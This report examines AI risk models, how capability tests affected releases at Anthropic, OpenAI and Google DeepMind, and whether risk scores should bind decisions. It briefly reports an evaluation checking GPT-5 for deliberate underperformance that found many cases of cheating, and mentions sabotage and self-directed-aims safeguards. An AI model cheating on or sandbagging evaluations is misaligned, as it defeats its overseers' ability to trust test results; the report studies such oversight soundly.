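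In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the expected damage was lower when attackers had AI. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to Claude's prediction that current tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to its estimates having narrower ranges than the baseline. Some human answers were also odd. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it.

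The team therefore advises against using the results directly for decisions without further validation, although it thinks they can help to set priorities. Someone deciding on a release would also find that the results leave out the filters and other safeguards a company could add, because the team assumes that criminals have full access to the AI system's dangerous abilities. The researchers say they could include safeguards as another factor. In the invented example, a 90% chance of keeping the AI's help from criminals altogether would cut the expected extra damage from $170 million to $17 million. That one estimate could easily change the decision. The nine scenarios also do not add up to the total risk of cyberattacks, which the researchers acknowledge a decision-maker would want to see.

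### Is the risk over the limit?

Some of the people behind the workshop report have proposed another method for AI-enabled cyberattacks, which starts from a limit on risk. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects. Each effect has a table giving its probability under every combination of its causes. The network estimates the probability that the threat crosses the limit. Crossing it triggers an agreed response, such as an audit or a pause in deployment. The network includes defences, so its users can see how much strengthening them would help.

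Murray's team also uses Bayesian networks, and its simulations could produce a probability of this kind. But the team models particular attacks stage by stage, while the other method focuses on the system of causes around a limit. Expected damage alone may not show whether an AI system breaks a limit. Suppose one system would cause $100 million of damage every year, and another has a 5% chance of causing $2 billion and otherwise causes none. Both have expected damage of $100 million, but if the limit is a 1% chance of damage above $1 billion, only the second system breaks it.

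The network's arrows cannot form a loop, so without extensions it cannot show attackers and defenders responding to each other. Its probability tables can also become very large, because an effect with three yes-or-no causes needs probabilities for eight combinations of causes, and one with ten needs them for 1,024.

A yes-or-no answer on whether damage would exceed a limit suits a release decision better than a dollar estimate, but it is hard to be sure of a "no". Jackson and colleagues report that many risk models give only a lower bound, because they cover some of the ways harm could happen and miss others. If a model estimates $270 million in damage and the limit is $200 million, the company knows it has a problem. If the limit is $1 billion, the company cannot conclude that the system is safe, because the missing scenarios might bring the total above the limit.

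Someone also has to set a limit on acceptable risk. In aviation, the US regulator requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. AI developers have no comparable figure. The EU's code of practice calls for companies to estimate risks, but they can use a word such as "moderate" instead of a number, so they can comply without calculating expected damage.

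### Checking the estimates

AI risk models estimate catastrophes that have not happened, so nobody can compare them with past events, as an insurer can with a flood model, or carry out the external validation that a medical model should have. Waiting for the catastrophes would defeat the purpose of the models. Experts at the workshop suggested partial checks, such as running a trial of one step in an attack and comparing the result with the estimate for that step. Researchers can also vary the inputs and see whether the conclusions hold. Conclusions that hold are reassuring, but they don't show that the model is correct.

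Ransomware is a partial exception, because it happens every year. Murray and colleagues point out that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, its builders know they have to review it. But victims often keep quiet about attacks, reports rarely note whether the criminals used AI, and estimates of the damage vary widely. As more criminals adopt AI, it will also become harder to know what they would have achieved without it.

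Most current risk models assume that the steps of an attack are independent, which is a further source of error because an AI system that is good at one step is probably good at others. If an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, it succeeds about 3% of the time when the steps are independent (0.5⁵) and 50% of the time when the same skill decides all five. Murray's team reduces the problem by asking for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded, and by tying the estimates to test scores. But the team does not link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although easier attacks would presumably attract more criminals.

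Modelling every link between inputs would take a lot of work. A risk model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten inputs has 45. Each added input brings more relationships that somebody has to estimate without data, which makes it hard to build the simple and complete model Little wanted.

### Tests that measure something else

Most tests of AI systems measure whether an ability exists under controlled conditions. A risk model needs an estimate of how often criminals would succeed against real companies that defend themselves. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that ability tests alone cannot measure risk, and that AI companies have little guidance on how to use the results in a risk model.

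For the cyberattack scenarios, for example, the researchers found no suitable test of social engineering (tricking people into giving up passwords or money), so they had to use scores for hacking tasks. The experts then had to infer from these scores how much an AI system would help someone who writes fraudulent emails. Jackson and colleagues see the heavy use of expert judgement as partly compensating for the tests' shortcomings. Better tests would probably improve the estimates more than a more elaborate calculation would.

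### Models that date quickly and have no owner

Most risk models describe one likely attack against one level of defence, but attackers and defenders change their methods, and AI systems improve. In October 2025, ten months before OpenAI reported its doubts about Astra, Murray's team based its idea of current ability on systems that could solve 55% of the Cybench tasks and 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks. The estimates also stop at a system that solves every task on the two tests, so they cannot distinguish between two systems that both do so.

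Few people know enough about both AI and cybercrime to update the estimates. The team approached 43 people to find its nine experts. One scenario can take the experts up to a month of part-time work, so a single panel might need most of a year to cover all nine scenarios. A company that wants to release a system in a few weeks would have to use old estimates or replace the experts with an AI system. The workshop's participants broadly agreed that new evidence, such as a much more capable system or a new kind of attack, should trigger an update, but they worried that the field lacks the resources to keep up.

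Participants did not agree on who should build and check the risk models. Some thought that developers should build at least the basic models, and that outside evaluators should check and extend them. Others pointed to insurers, product-testing laboratories and standards agencies as examples to follow. Participants thought that the same organisation should not advise a developer and later audit it. They also favoured a central body that would compare many independent risk models, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate, although governments have put political pressure on that panel.

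A developer may be reluctant to publish a dangerous scenario before it has a remedy, because it could face lawsuits or bad publicity and the details could help attackers. Participants suggested legal protection for those who disclose in good faith, and fuller disclosure to trusted technical bodies than to the public. Until somebody takes on the job of keeping estimates up to date, a company that wanted a current one for its next release would have to build it itself and then persuade outsiders to trust it.

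### The case for rough rankings

A company already roughly ranks risks when it decides which ones to track, so the alternative to a numerical ranking is usually an unexplained one. With numbers, people can see exactly where they disagree. Anyone can also see when a numerical prediction turns out to be wrong, which is much less likely when the prediction uses a word such as "significantly".

Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement between risk models on the order of options may matter more for decisions than accurate totals. For example, two models could give different estimates of how much damage each of three safeguards would prevent, but still rank the safeguards in the same order.

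| Safeguard | Damage prevented, first risk model | Damage prevented, second risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests | $900 million | $90 million |
| Checks on users' identity | $300 million | $40 million |
| Slower release | $100 million | $10 million |

The totals from the two risk models differ by about a factor of ten, but filters come first in both. If the three options cost about the same and a company can afford only one, it should choose filters whichever model is right. The ranking doesn't show whether the filters are worth $200 million, on which the two models differ, or whether the system would be safe enough to release with them. A rough ranking can therefore help a company decide what to test or fix first long before anyone should rely on it for a release decision.

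The cyberattack results suggest that AI helps attackers most with getting in, running their own code and doing the final damage, though the pattern varied a good deal between scenarios. The human experts disagreed far more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the other quantities have no upper limit. Even so, better data on criminals might narrow the estimates more than another hacking test would.

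Agreement between risk models is reassuring only if the models could have made different mistakes. All nine cyberattack scenarios use the same two tests, and eight use the same simulated experts, so a common bias could produce the same order in all of them. Ziosi and colleagues add that numerical scores can create a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them to compare different kinds of risk or to allocate resources, which is the main use of a ranking. A funder can guard against this by sorting risks into broad groups. The top five risks in the Delphi ranking belong in one group, and the choice among them should depend on what the money could achieve.

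## When test results changed an AI release and when they did not

Numerical risk rankings have had little visible effect on releases, but AI developers do test their models against capability thresholds. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs websites that track AI companies' safety work, wrote in 2025 that he did not expect test results to affect companies' safeguards or release decisions much in practice. Anthropic, however, says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that its thresholds did push it to develop stronger safeguards.

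Stein-Perlman gave two main reasons. Companies published scores without explaining what score would have changed their minds, and they often failed to get a model to perform as well as it could. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. METR, a nonprofit in California that tests AI models, had already reached 0.51 with the older Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic said the two scores were not directly comparable.

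A test result changed a release if the company would probably have acted differently without the test. A worrying result can lead the company to delay the release, restrict access or add safeguards. A reassuring result usually leaves the plan unchanged, but the test may still have mattered, because a worse result might have changed the plan.

### Anthropic's stronger safeguards, May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a set of protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which no earlier Anthropic model had needed. The protections include filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model.

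Anthropic announced at the time that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 required ASL-3 protections. Its policy required them if a model had reached the weapons threshold, or if Anthropic had not shown that the model was far enough below it. Test results could therefore change the decision only by exempting a model from the safeguards. Anthropic used its tests to exempt Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day under the ordinary protections. Stein-Perlman objected that Anthropic never explained how it had reached that conclusion.

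Opus 4 would probably have had the same safeguards without the tests, since the policy required them by default. The test results made more difference to Sonnet 4. The policy probably mattered more than either set of results. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began preparing the safeguards when its newest model, Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, because it expected later models might. The safeguards include filters that use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate requests, so a company with no such policy would have had less reason to build them early.

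Shortly before the release, on 14 May, Anthropic also narrowed the policy's ASL-3 security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders. Until then, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticises the company for altering an earlier commitment.

The safeguards worked less fully than the announcement implied. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters' coverage. The disclosure raised the company's risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low". A test result can therefore change the decision on paper more than it changes the protection users get.

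### The zone of ambiguity in biology

By February 2026 Anthropic was still unsure whether its models had crossed the weapons threshold, a situation it called a "zone of ambiguity". The models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But the results did not show that the risk was high, because answering questions about biology is different from doing biological work.

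*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on computer-based biology problems. Those with AI models got over 17% right, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet. The paper describes the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. The ratio of the two percentages is about 3.4.

The other experiment took place in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus. Nobody taught them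 the methods or told them which materials to use.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, but chance could explain the gap. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

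These results are consistent with the model giving no help or more than doubling a novice's chances of success. Too few people completed the core tasks for the trial to have much chance of settling the question. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, it would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as it had.

The trial ended in August 2025, but the paper did not appear until the following February, by which time Anthropic had released more capable models. The company had supported the trial, and it gave this delay as one reason such evidence remains ambiguous.

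The trial does not seem to have changed Anthropic's decision. In 2025 the company said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. After the trial it kept them and promised in its new policy to maintain them. This is reasonable if removing a necessary filter could help someone make a weapon and keeping an unnecessary one mainly inconveniences biologists.

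Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the annoyance is costly. In a reply reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he wrote that competitors advertise their looser biology filters to win customers. He defended Anthropic's stricter filters by citing "concerning results" in trials of how much AI helps novices, and misuse attempts that the company had blocked. The laboratory trial alone would not justify the word "concerning", so he may have had other trials in mind.

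### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic lists the versions of its policy on its website. The changes below bear most directly on tests and releases.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | First version, with safeguards tied to capability thresholds |
| October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of every three |
| March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; the threshold for automated research split into two |
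| May 2025 | Fewer insiders covered by the ASL-3 security standard |
| February 2026 | Complete rewrite, with regular Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals |
| April 2026 | Clearer definition of the research threshold; the Long-Term Benefit Trust may request outside reviews |
| May 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |

The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy removed its most demanding promise. Anthropic had described the original policy as a commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. GovAI read this as implying a pause if the safeguards were not ready. A footnote had always let Anthropic relax its standards in some circumstances, and the 2024 version widened the exception to cover cases where rivals lacked equivalent safeguards. Since April 2026 the policy has stated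 that Anthropic remains free to pause, which is much weaker than a promise to pause.

Anthropic said that uncertain test results gave it a weak case for persuading other companies and governments to act. It also thought it might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone, and that the US government had moved towards promoting AI and away from regulating it. GovAI's researchers add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

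Anthropic's old policy required the company to write a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own aims if the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company hesitantly concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. Two weeks later, its new policy raised the threshold and dropped the requirement to write the case.

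Anthropic did publish a sabotage report on Opus 4.6, which covers some of the same material, and GovAI found that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard. But the uncertain result probably affected the policy more than the release. A clear result might have affected the release more, since Anthropic would then have had to write the detailed case or change the rule when a model had plainly broken it.

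In May 2026, METR published an outside review of what Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February, had concluded about automated research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was low, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. The main model in question, Opus 4.6, had been available since February, so the review came too late to affect the decision to release it.

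Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of Anthropic, called the company's new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He still expected it to have some influence on what the company does.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic's costliest restriction on a release was over cyberattacks, a risk that its thresholds do not cover. According to Amodei's reply, the company had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then it offered them only to selected partners, to help them find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. It later extended this programme, Project Glasswing, to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

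Anthropic held the models back for about four months, although its policy did not require it to. Earlier versions of the policy had listed cyberattacks only as something to assess, and the February rewrite removed even that. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably gave up much of its lead over competitors by delaying.

The evidence of what Mythos could do probably changed this decision. If the models had been no better than their predecessors at finding software flaws, Anthropic would have had no safety reason to restrict them. Anthropic may also have had other reasons, since a limited release needs less computing power and can attract attention from large customers. Mowshowitz thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of the costly decisions Amodei listed, though he does not specify which.

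Anthropic has since made restricted access routine. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the company released two variants of the same model, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Only organisations that pass a check can use Mythos, for cybersecurity work or biomedical research. Test results are now less closely tied to a yes-or-no release decision, because the company can give some users abilities it withholds from others.

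### OpenAI

OpenAI's own staff thought the company had released its GPT-4o model too soon. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the model's safety tests into about a week to meet a May launch date, and had planned the launch party before the results were in. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The tests might have stopped a very dangerous model, but with the date already fixed, a doubtful result would have been unlikely to delay the launch.

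In February 2025 OpenAI gave subscribers access to a research tool called deep research, and published the full safety report about three weeks later. Two months after that, it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, on the grounds that the model was not at the frontier. OpenAI may have tested both adequately before release, but outsiders could not check the tests until afterwards, so any mistake in the company's interpretation would have come to light too late to affect the release.

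The more important decisions concerned biological weapons. When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, it said several tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It concluded that o3 had not reached the "high" level, at which its framework calls for safeguards before release. Stein-Perlman pointed out that o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of the four tests OpenAI reported and nearly reached the maximum score on the fourth. OpenAI did not explain what score would have counted as high.

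In July 2025 OpenAI treated its new product ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. It did the same for the reasoning version of GPT-5 in August. These decisions resemble Anthropic's in May, and Anthropic cites GPT-5's filters as evidence that its own policy influenced competitors. The tests probably brought the safeguards forward, because OpenAI no longer had evidence that the risk was low, but they do not seem to have prevented a release.

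OpenAI's February 2026 release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, led to a dispute over what its framework required. As a precaution, the company treated the model as reaching the framework's high level for cybersecurity, and set up a programme to give vetted security professionals wider access. Without test results suggesting this level, it would have had little reason to restrict ordinary users. Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards against the model acting on its own aims, which the group said the framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require them only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Whether the test results also triggered these safeguards therefore depended on how the company read an unclear sentence.

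The August 2026 warning about Astra concerned the higher, "critical" level, at which OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards even during development. By November OpenAI had released models under the Astra name. The warning's effect on the release decision is harder to judge than that of the 2025 precautions, because OpenAI's evidence was still preliminary when it gave the warning, and we can't tell from the order of events whether the warning delayed the release.

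OpenAI has also let outsiders test models before release, including METR, which evaluated GPT-5 and, in 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes the GPT-5 evaluation. METR used AI to review the model's reasoning, which helped it conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, though the review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the results might be misleading. The GPT-5 results were mostly reassuring, so they don't show what OpenAI would have done with alarming ones.

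### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind published its first framework in 2024. It sets capability thresholds, called "critical capability levels", and lower alert levels meant to give a warning before a model reaches them. In its best-known lapse, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a safety document, known as a model card, until mid-April. Google described the first version as experimental. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its transparency commitments.

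When Google published its test results in its technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models, it said that 2.5 Pro had reached the alert level for cyberattacks but not the critical level. Google said it would test for this ability more often and speed up its work on safeguards, and it kept the model on the market. The result probably changed later tests and preparations, which is the purpose of an alert level, but it did not change the release.

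For biology, Google concluded that 2.5 Pro was below the critical level because it did not "consistently or completely" help with the hardest steps. Stein-Perlman found this hard to assess, since Google gave scores on six multiple-choice tests without human results for comparison. In August 2025 Google reported that a more powerful version, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the alert level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It released the model with additional safeguards. The test result is the most likely reason for the added safeguards, because Google had not announced the same alert for 2.5 Pro.

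Google has also shown how much a conclusion can depend on the test method. It first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, but the score rose to about 0.72 when it later allowed the model several attempts at each task. An error of that size could put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Google deserves credit for correcting the score after publication, but a release based on the first score would have relied on a serious underestimate.

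Google's record is closer to OpenAI's than to Anthropic's decision on Mythos. Google's test results led it to add safeguards and run more tests. It also restricted Deep Think to subscribers on its most expensive plan, but that looks like a commercial decision, since anyone could pay for the plan.

### The threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research depends on whether progress has doubled or the company expects it to. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code added to the company's products, but Anthropic did not yet believe that research was moving twice as fast.

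The estimate in the confidential version was less certain. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that this version gave a central estimate just below two and described the true figure as more likely to be lower than higher, but plausibly above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

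In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. However, it thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, and it believed the August report had understated the acceleration.

METR based its review on a larger study. Between August and October, METR saw scores for unreleased models and interviewed about 15 staff, but it did not try the models itself. It estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the main measurement, a combined score on many ability tests, which had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval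 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable assumptions about test difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

The measurement is too uncertain to show whether the rate is above or below two. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the evidence indicated Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, but someone who preferred the lower estimates could conclude the opposite without error.

Outsiders also have trouble checking METR's judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other companies go faster and so increase the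 risk.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 four days after METR's review. The next day, in an amended filing for its sale of shares, it disclosed that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Companies can face lawsuits over misleading statements in such filings, which gave Anthropic a reason to disclose a threshold it might soon cross anyway.

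The finding probably made no difference to the November release. According to GovAI's analysis of the policy, meeting the research threshold committed Anthropic to pursuing its published safety goals but did not oblige it to hold back a model. Once a model has crossed the threshold, however, its Risk Report needs an outside review if Anthropic redacts important parts. METR's work may have influenced the disclosure, but McCandlish had already promised a report on where the company stood against its policy, so Anthropic might well have disclosed the same thing a few weeks later without METR's work.

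## Whether a score should bind the decision or only inform it

People who want organisations to use their risk scores disagree about whether a score should settle the decision or advise a person who can decide differently. Anthropic's previous policy, for example, called for much stronger safeguards or a pause at a point comparable to its current research threshold. The version that replaced it in February 2026 does not require Anthropic to hold back a model that meets that threshold.

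Most real arrangements fall somewhere in between.

| How far the score binds | Example | What the person may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Virginia's sentencing score | Ignore the recommendation without giving a reason |
| Compulsory reading | Kentucky's bail score | Consult the score, then depart from it |
| An ordered list | Boston's restaurant lists | Skip restaurants, despite a request to work down the list |
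| Approval to depart | Allegheny County's child welfare score | Drop a "mandatory" case if a supervisor agrees |
| A fixed rule | US deadlines for fixing flaws in government software | Choose only how to meet the deadline |

### The case for a binding rule

A rule is hard to bend if somebody wrote it before knowing whom it would inconvenience. People who decide case by case can nearly always find something unusual about a case, and they tend to look harder when the score is unwelcome. A company that has announced a launch date may sincerely believe that a worrying test result is a fluke, but if it has a rule, it must either delay the launch or break the rule openly.

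*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), which draws on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts, reports that judges in pretrial hearings invoked risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. This eased the pressure on them from heavy caseloads, public scrutiny and their duty to protect the public. A judge who is free to leave out the score when it does not support detention can make almost any detention look well founded. Interviews cannot establish how often this happens, but requiring judges to apply the score in every case would remove the opportunity.

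A rule also makes it visible when staff do not use the score. If the score is only advice, a manager who sees a decision that departs from it cannot tell whether the person considered the score and disagreed or never looked at it. If staff need approval to depart from the score, each departure leaves a record that can be counted.

### The case for advice

Whoever writes a rule that ties decisions to a score has to guess what future cases will look like. A hospital might decide that every patient above a certain score goes to intensive care, and then face an epidemic in which half the ward is above it. Such a rule also carries the score's errors into decisions. When a software error gave Allegheny County's call screeners wrong scores, the screeners caught many of the mistakes because they were allowed to override the score.

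Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model an organisation that can give the final say either to a person or to an AI system. The system's choices may be closer to what the organisation wants, but the person will put effort into learning about the options only if there is a reason to. An inspector who can never change the list, for example, has little reason to form an opinion about it. An organisation that needs this effort is therefore more likely to leave the decision to the person, and may even spend less on making the AI system reliable. The argument is purely theoretical, and it matters only where people can learn something that the system doesn't know.

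### When overrides help

Suppose a score sorts 100 cases into "act now" and "wait", and gets 90 of them right. Staff who can override it freely do so 30 times, correcting eight of its ten mistakes but also reversing 22 correct answers. If the organisation allowed them only ten overrides, they might save them for the cases they felt surest about and be right six times.

| Arrangement | Mistakes corrected | Correct answers reversed | Wrong decisions in the end |
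|---|---|---|---|
| No overrides | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Free overrides | 8 | 22 | 24 |
| At most ten overrides | 6 | 4 | 8 |

Overrides reduce the number of errors only if more than half of them are right. When one kind of error does more harm than the other, the threshold depends on the direction of the override. If leaving a dangerous case to wait does five times as much harm as acting needlessly, moving a case up is worthwhile when the chance of being right is more than one in six, and moving one down only when it is more than five in six. This is a reason to let staff raise a case's priority freely but require approval to lower it, much as Allegheny County does for its mandatory cases.

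Whether staff pass this test depends on how much they know beyond what the score includes, so evidence from one workplace may not apply to another.

### Kentucky: judges must look

In the Kentucky system that Megan Stevenson described in 2018, judges must consult a risk score when setting bail but can depart from it. Virginia's judges could also ignore their score, and they followed fewer than half of its recommendations for an alternative punishment.

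Albright found that a lenient recommendation raised lenient bail decisions by 50% in marginal cases. For example, if judges would otherwise have been lenient in 30 of 100 such cases, the recommendation would raise that to 45. That is a large effect for advice, though the comparison with Virginia is rough because the decisions and laws differ.

Albright's explanation works even if the score gives judges no new information. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, the mistake is visible, whereas nobody can see that a person in jail would have behaved well if free. A lenient recommendation gives the judge something to point to if the release goes wrong. The judges in the four-court interviews also used scores to protect themselves from blame, but for punitive decisions. An advisory score can therefore support whichever decision a judge is under pressure to make, or allow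 one the judge was afraid to make. Which happens may depend on what the form recommends as well as on the judge's freedom to depart from it.

### Boston: inspectors could skip the list

In Boston, the head restaurant inspector asked inspectors to rank the restaurants in their own areas in the order they intended to visit them. The city then shuffled these rankings with picks made by algorithms and asked inspectors to work down the resulting lists. In the 2022 draft of their study, Kim and colleagues report that the lists held 1,042 restaurants and that inspectors reached only 361 of them.

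The order was random, so an inspector who followed the instruction would have visited roughly the same share of each method's picks, but the inspectors strongly favoured their own picks. Dislike of algorithms is an unlikely reason, since the city told them only that its data team had used data to add restaurants.

When inspectors overrode the algorithms, the restaurants they chose had fewer violations than the algorithms' picks. Kim and colleagues checked whether the overrides served other aims, but found little sign that they reduced travel, reached more overdue restaurants, or prioritised popular restaurants or serious violations. They think inspectors may have relied on their own rules of thumb about which kinds of restaurant have problems.

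Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing City Government*, had already studied how prediction contests could make inspections more accurate. In the later pilot, the city had better predictions but lost much of their value when inspectors made decisions. This is the best field evidence for binding staff more tightly to the score, and it suggests that the inspectors would have failed the more-than-half test.

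But a strict rule would also have had problems. Inspectors could not have finished the lists, so the city would have had to shorten them first. Past violations partly reflect how strict the last inspector was, so a rule based on them could keep sending inspectors back to restaurants that had once had a strict inspector. Other cities also offer no example to copy. Of the 29 departments the researchers interviewed for the draft, a few had tried algorithms, but none had kept them.

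### Letting people adjust a forecast slightly

In the three experiments of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested an arrangement between advice and a binding rule. Participants used nine facts about real high school students to predict each student's percentile on a maths test, and earned more for accurate predictions. After learning that a statistical model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average, they could use its predictions instead of their own.

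In the first experiment, with 288 people, some had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's unchanged forecasts, and only 32% chose the model. When people could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. In a third group, people could change the model's forecasts for 10 of the 20 students by any amount, and 73% chose it.

The second experiment varied the size of the allowance among 816 people recruited online.

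| Largest change allowed to each forecast | Chose the model | Average change made by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

People seemed to want some control but did not care much how much they had. They did not even use all of it.

The third experiment, with 818 people, had two rounds. In the first, the researchers assigned some participants to the unaltered model, some to limited adjustment and some to free adjustment. Everybody then learned how well they had done and chose a method for the second round. In that round, people who chose limited adjustment missed by 17.9 percentiles on average, about as good as the model alone (18.2) and better than free adjustment (20.3) or people's own forecasts (24.5). Because people chose their own methods, these gaps may partly reflect differences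 between the people who chose each one. A fairer comparison is between participants who were randomly offered either limited or free adjustment among their choices, and those offered limited adjustment did better.

Of the people who had to use the unaltered model in the first round, 12% chose to use it later, compared with 30% of those who had been able to adjust it. However, the first group had made no forecasts of their own, so they had not seen how badly they might do.

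The first round still gives some support to binding rules, because people tied to the model did at least as well as everyone else. If an organisation can enforce a rule, and the model has all the information that staff have, loosening the rule will not improve accuracy, but staff may otherwise resent the rule or push to get rid of it. The participants were students and online workers with no inside knowledge, and the researchers accept that larger adjustments can help when people have information that the model lacks.

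The version in which people could overrule half the forecasts is a closer match for decisions such as whether to investigate a family or release an AI system. Staff can't adjust such a decision by two percentiles, but an organisation can limit how many exceptions they make.

### Fisher's two modes

Marshall Fisher's work on logistics models led him to think that a model works only if it is fully automated or an aid under a manager's direction. In an email printed by Little, he described the automated kind as "untouched by human hands". His automated models planned delivery routes overnight and set the stock levels at which shops reorder millions of items. They had to be very accurate, but nobody needed to understand them once they had passed a trial period. When a manager was in charge, a simple and transparent model beat a sophisticated one every time.

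Fisher also noticed that managers sometimes move from one mode to the other. After using a simple aid for a while, they may tire of maintaining it and know more exactly what they want, and so be ready for an automated model to take over. This suggests that an organisation could start by using the score as advice, record how the overrides turn out, and make the score binding only after it has worked well. Fisher's evidence is his own career, but it explains why so many of the models in hospitals and courts fare badly. They are complicated statistical formulas under the direction of a professional, the combination behind most of his failures.

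Acting on a score automatically suits decisions that recur thousands of times and whose results arrive quickly. Restaurant inspections come fairly close to this description. Powerful AI models are released too rarely for this, so a developer that binds itself to its test results is relying on a score that has had no trial period.

### Karnofsky's argument against rigid commitments

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of an AI safety framework, and GovAI notes that he later led the rewrite of Anthropic's framework. He argues from his experience at the company that commitments can push people towards the wrong work if they turn out to be badly chosen.

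Karnofsky credits the old policy with one clear success. Stopping people from tricking a model into helping with weapons requires researchers to build filters, engineers to run them cheaply inside products, and other staff to handle complaints from customers whose legitimate requests the filters block. Many of these people had other priorities. He believes they did the work because the policy had made it a public goal of the company, and that Anthropic would not otherwise have reached the same level of protection.

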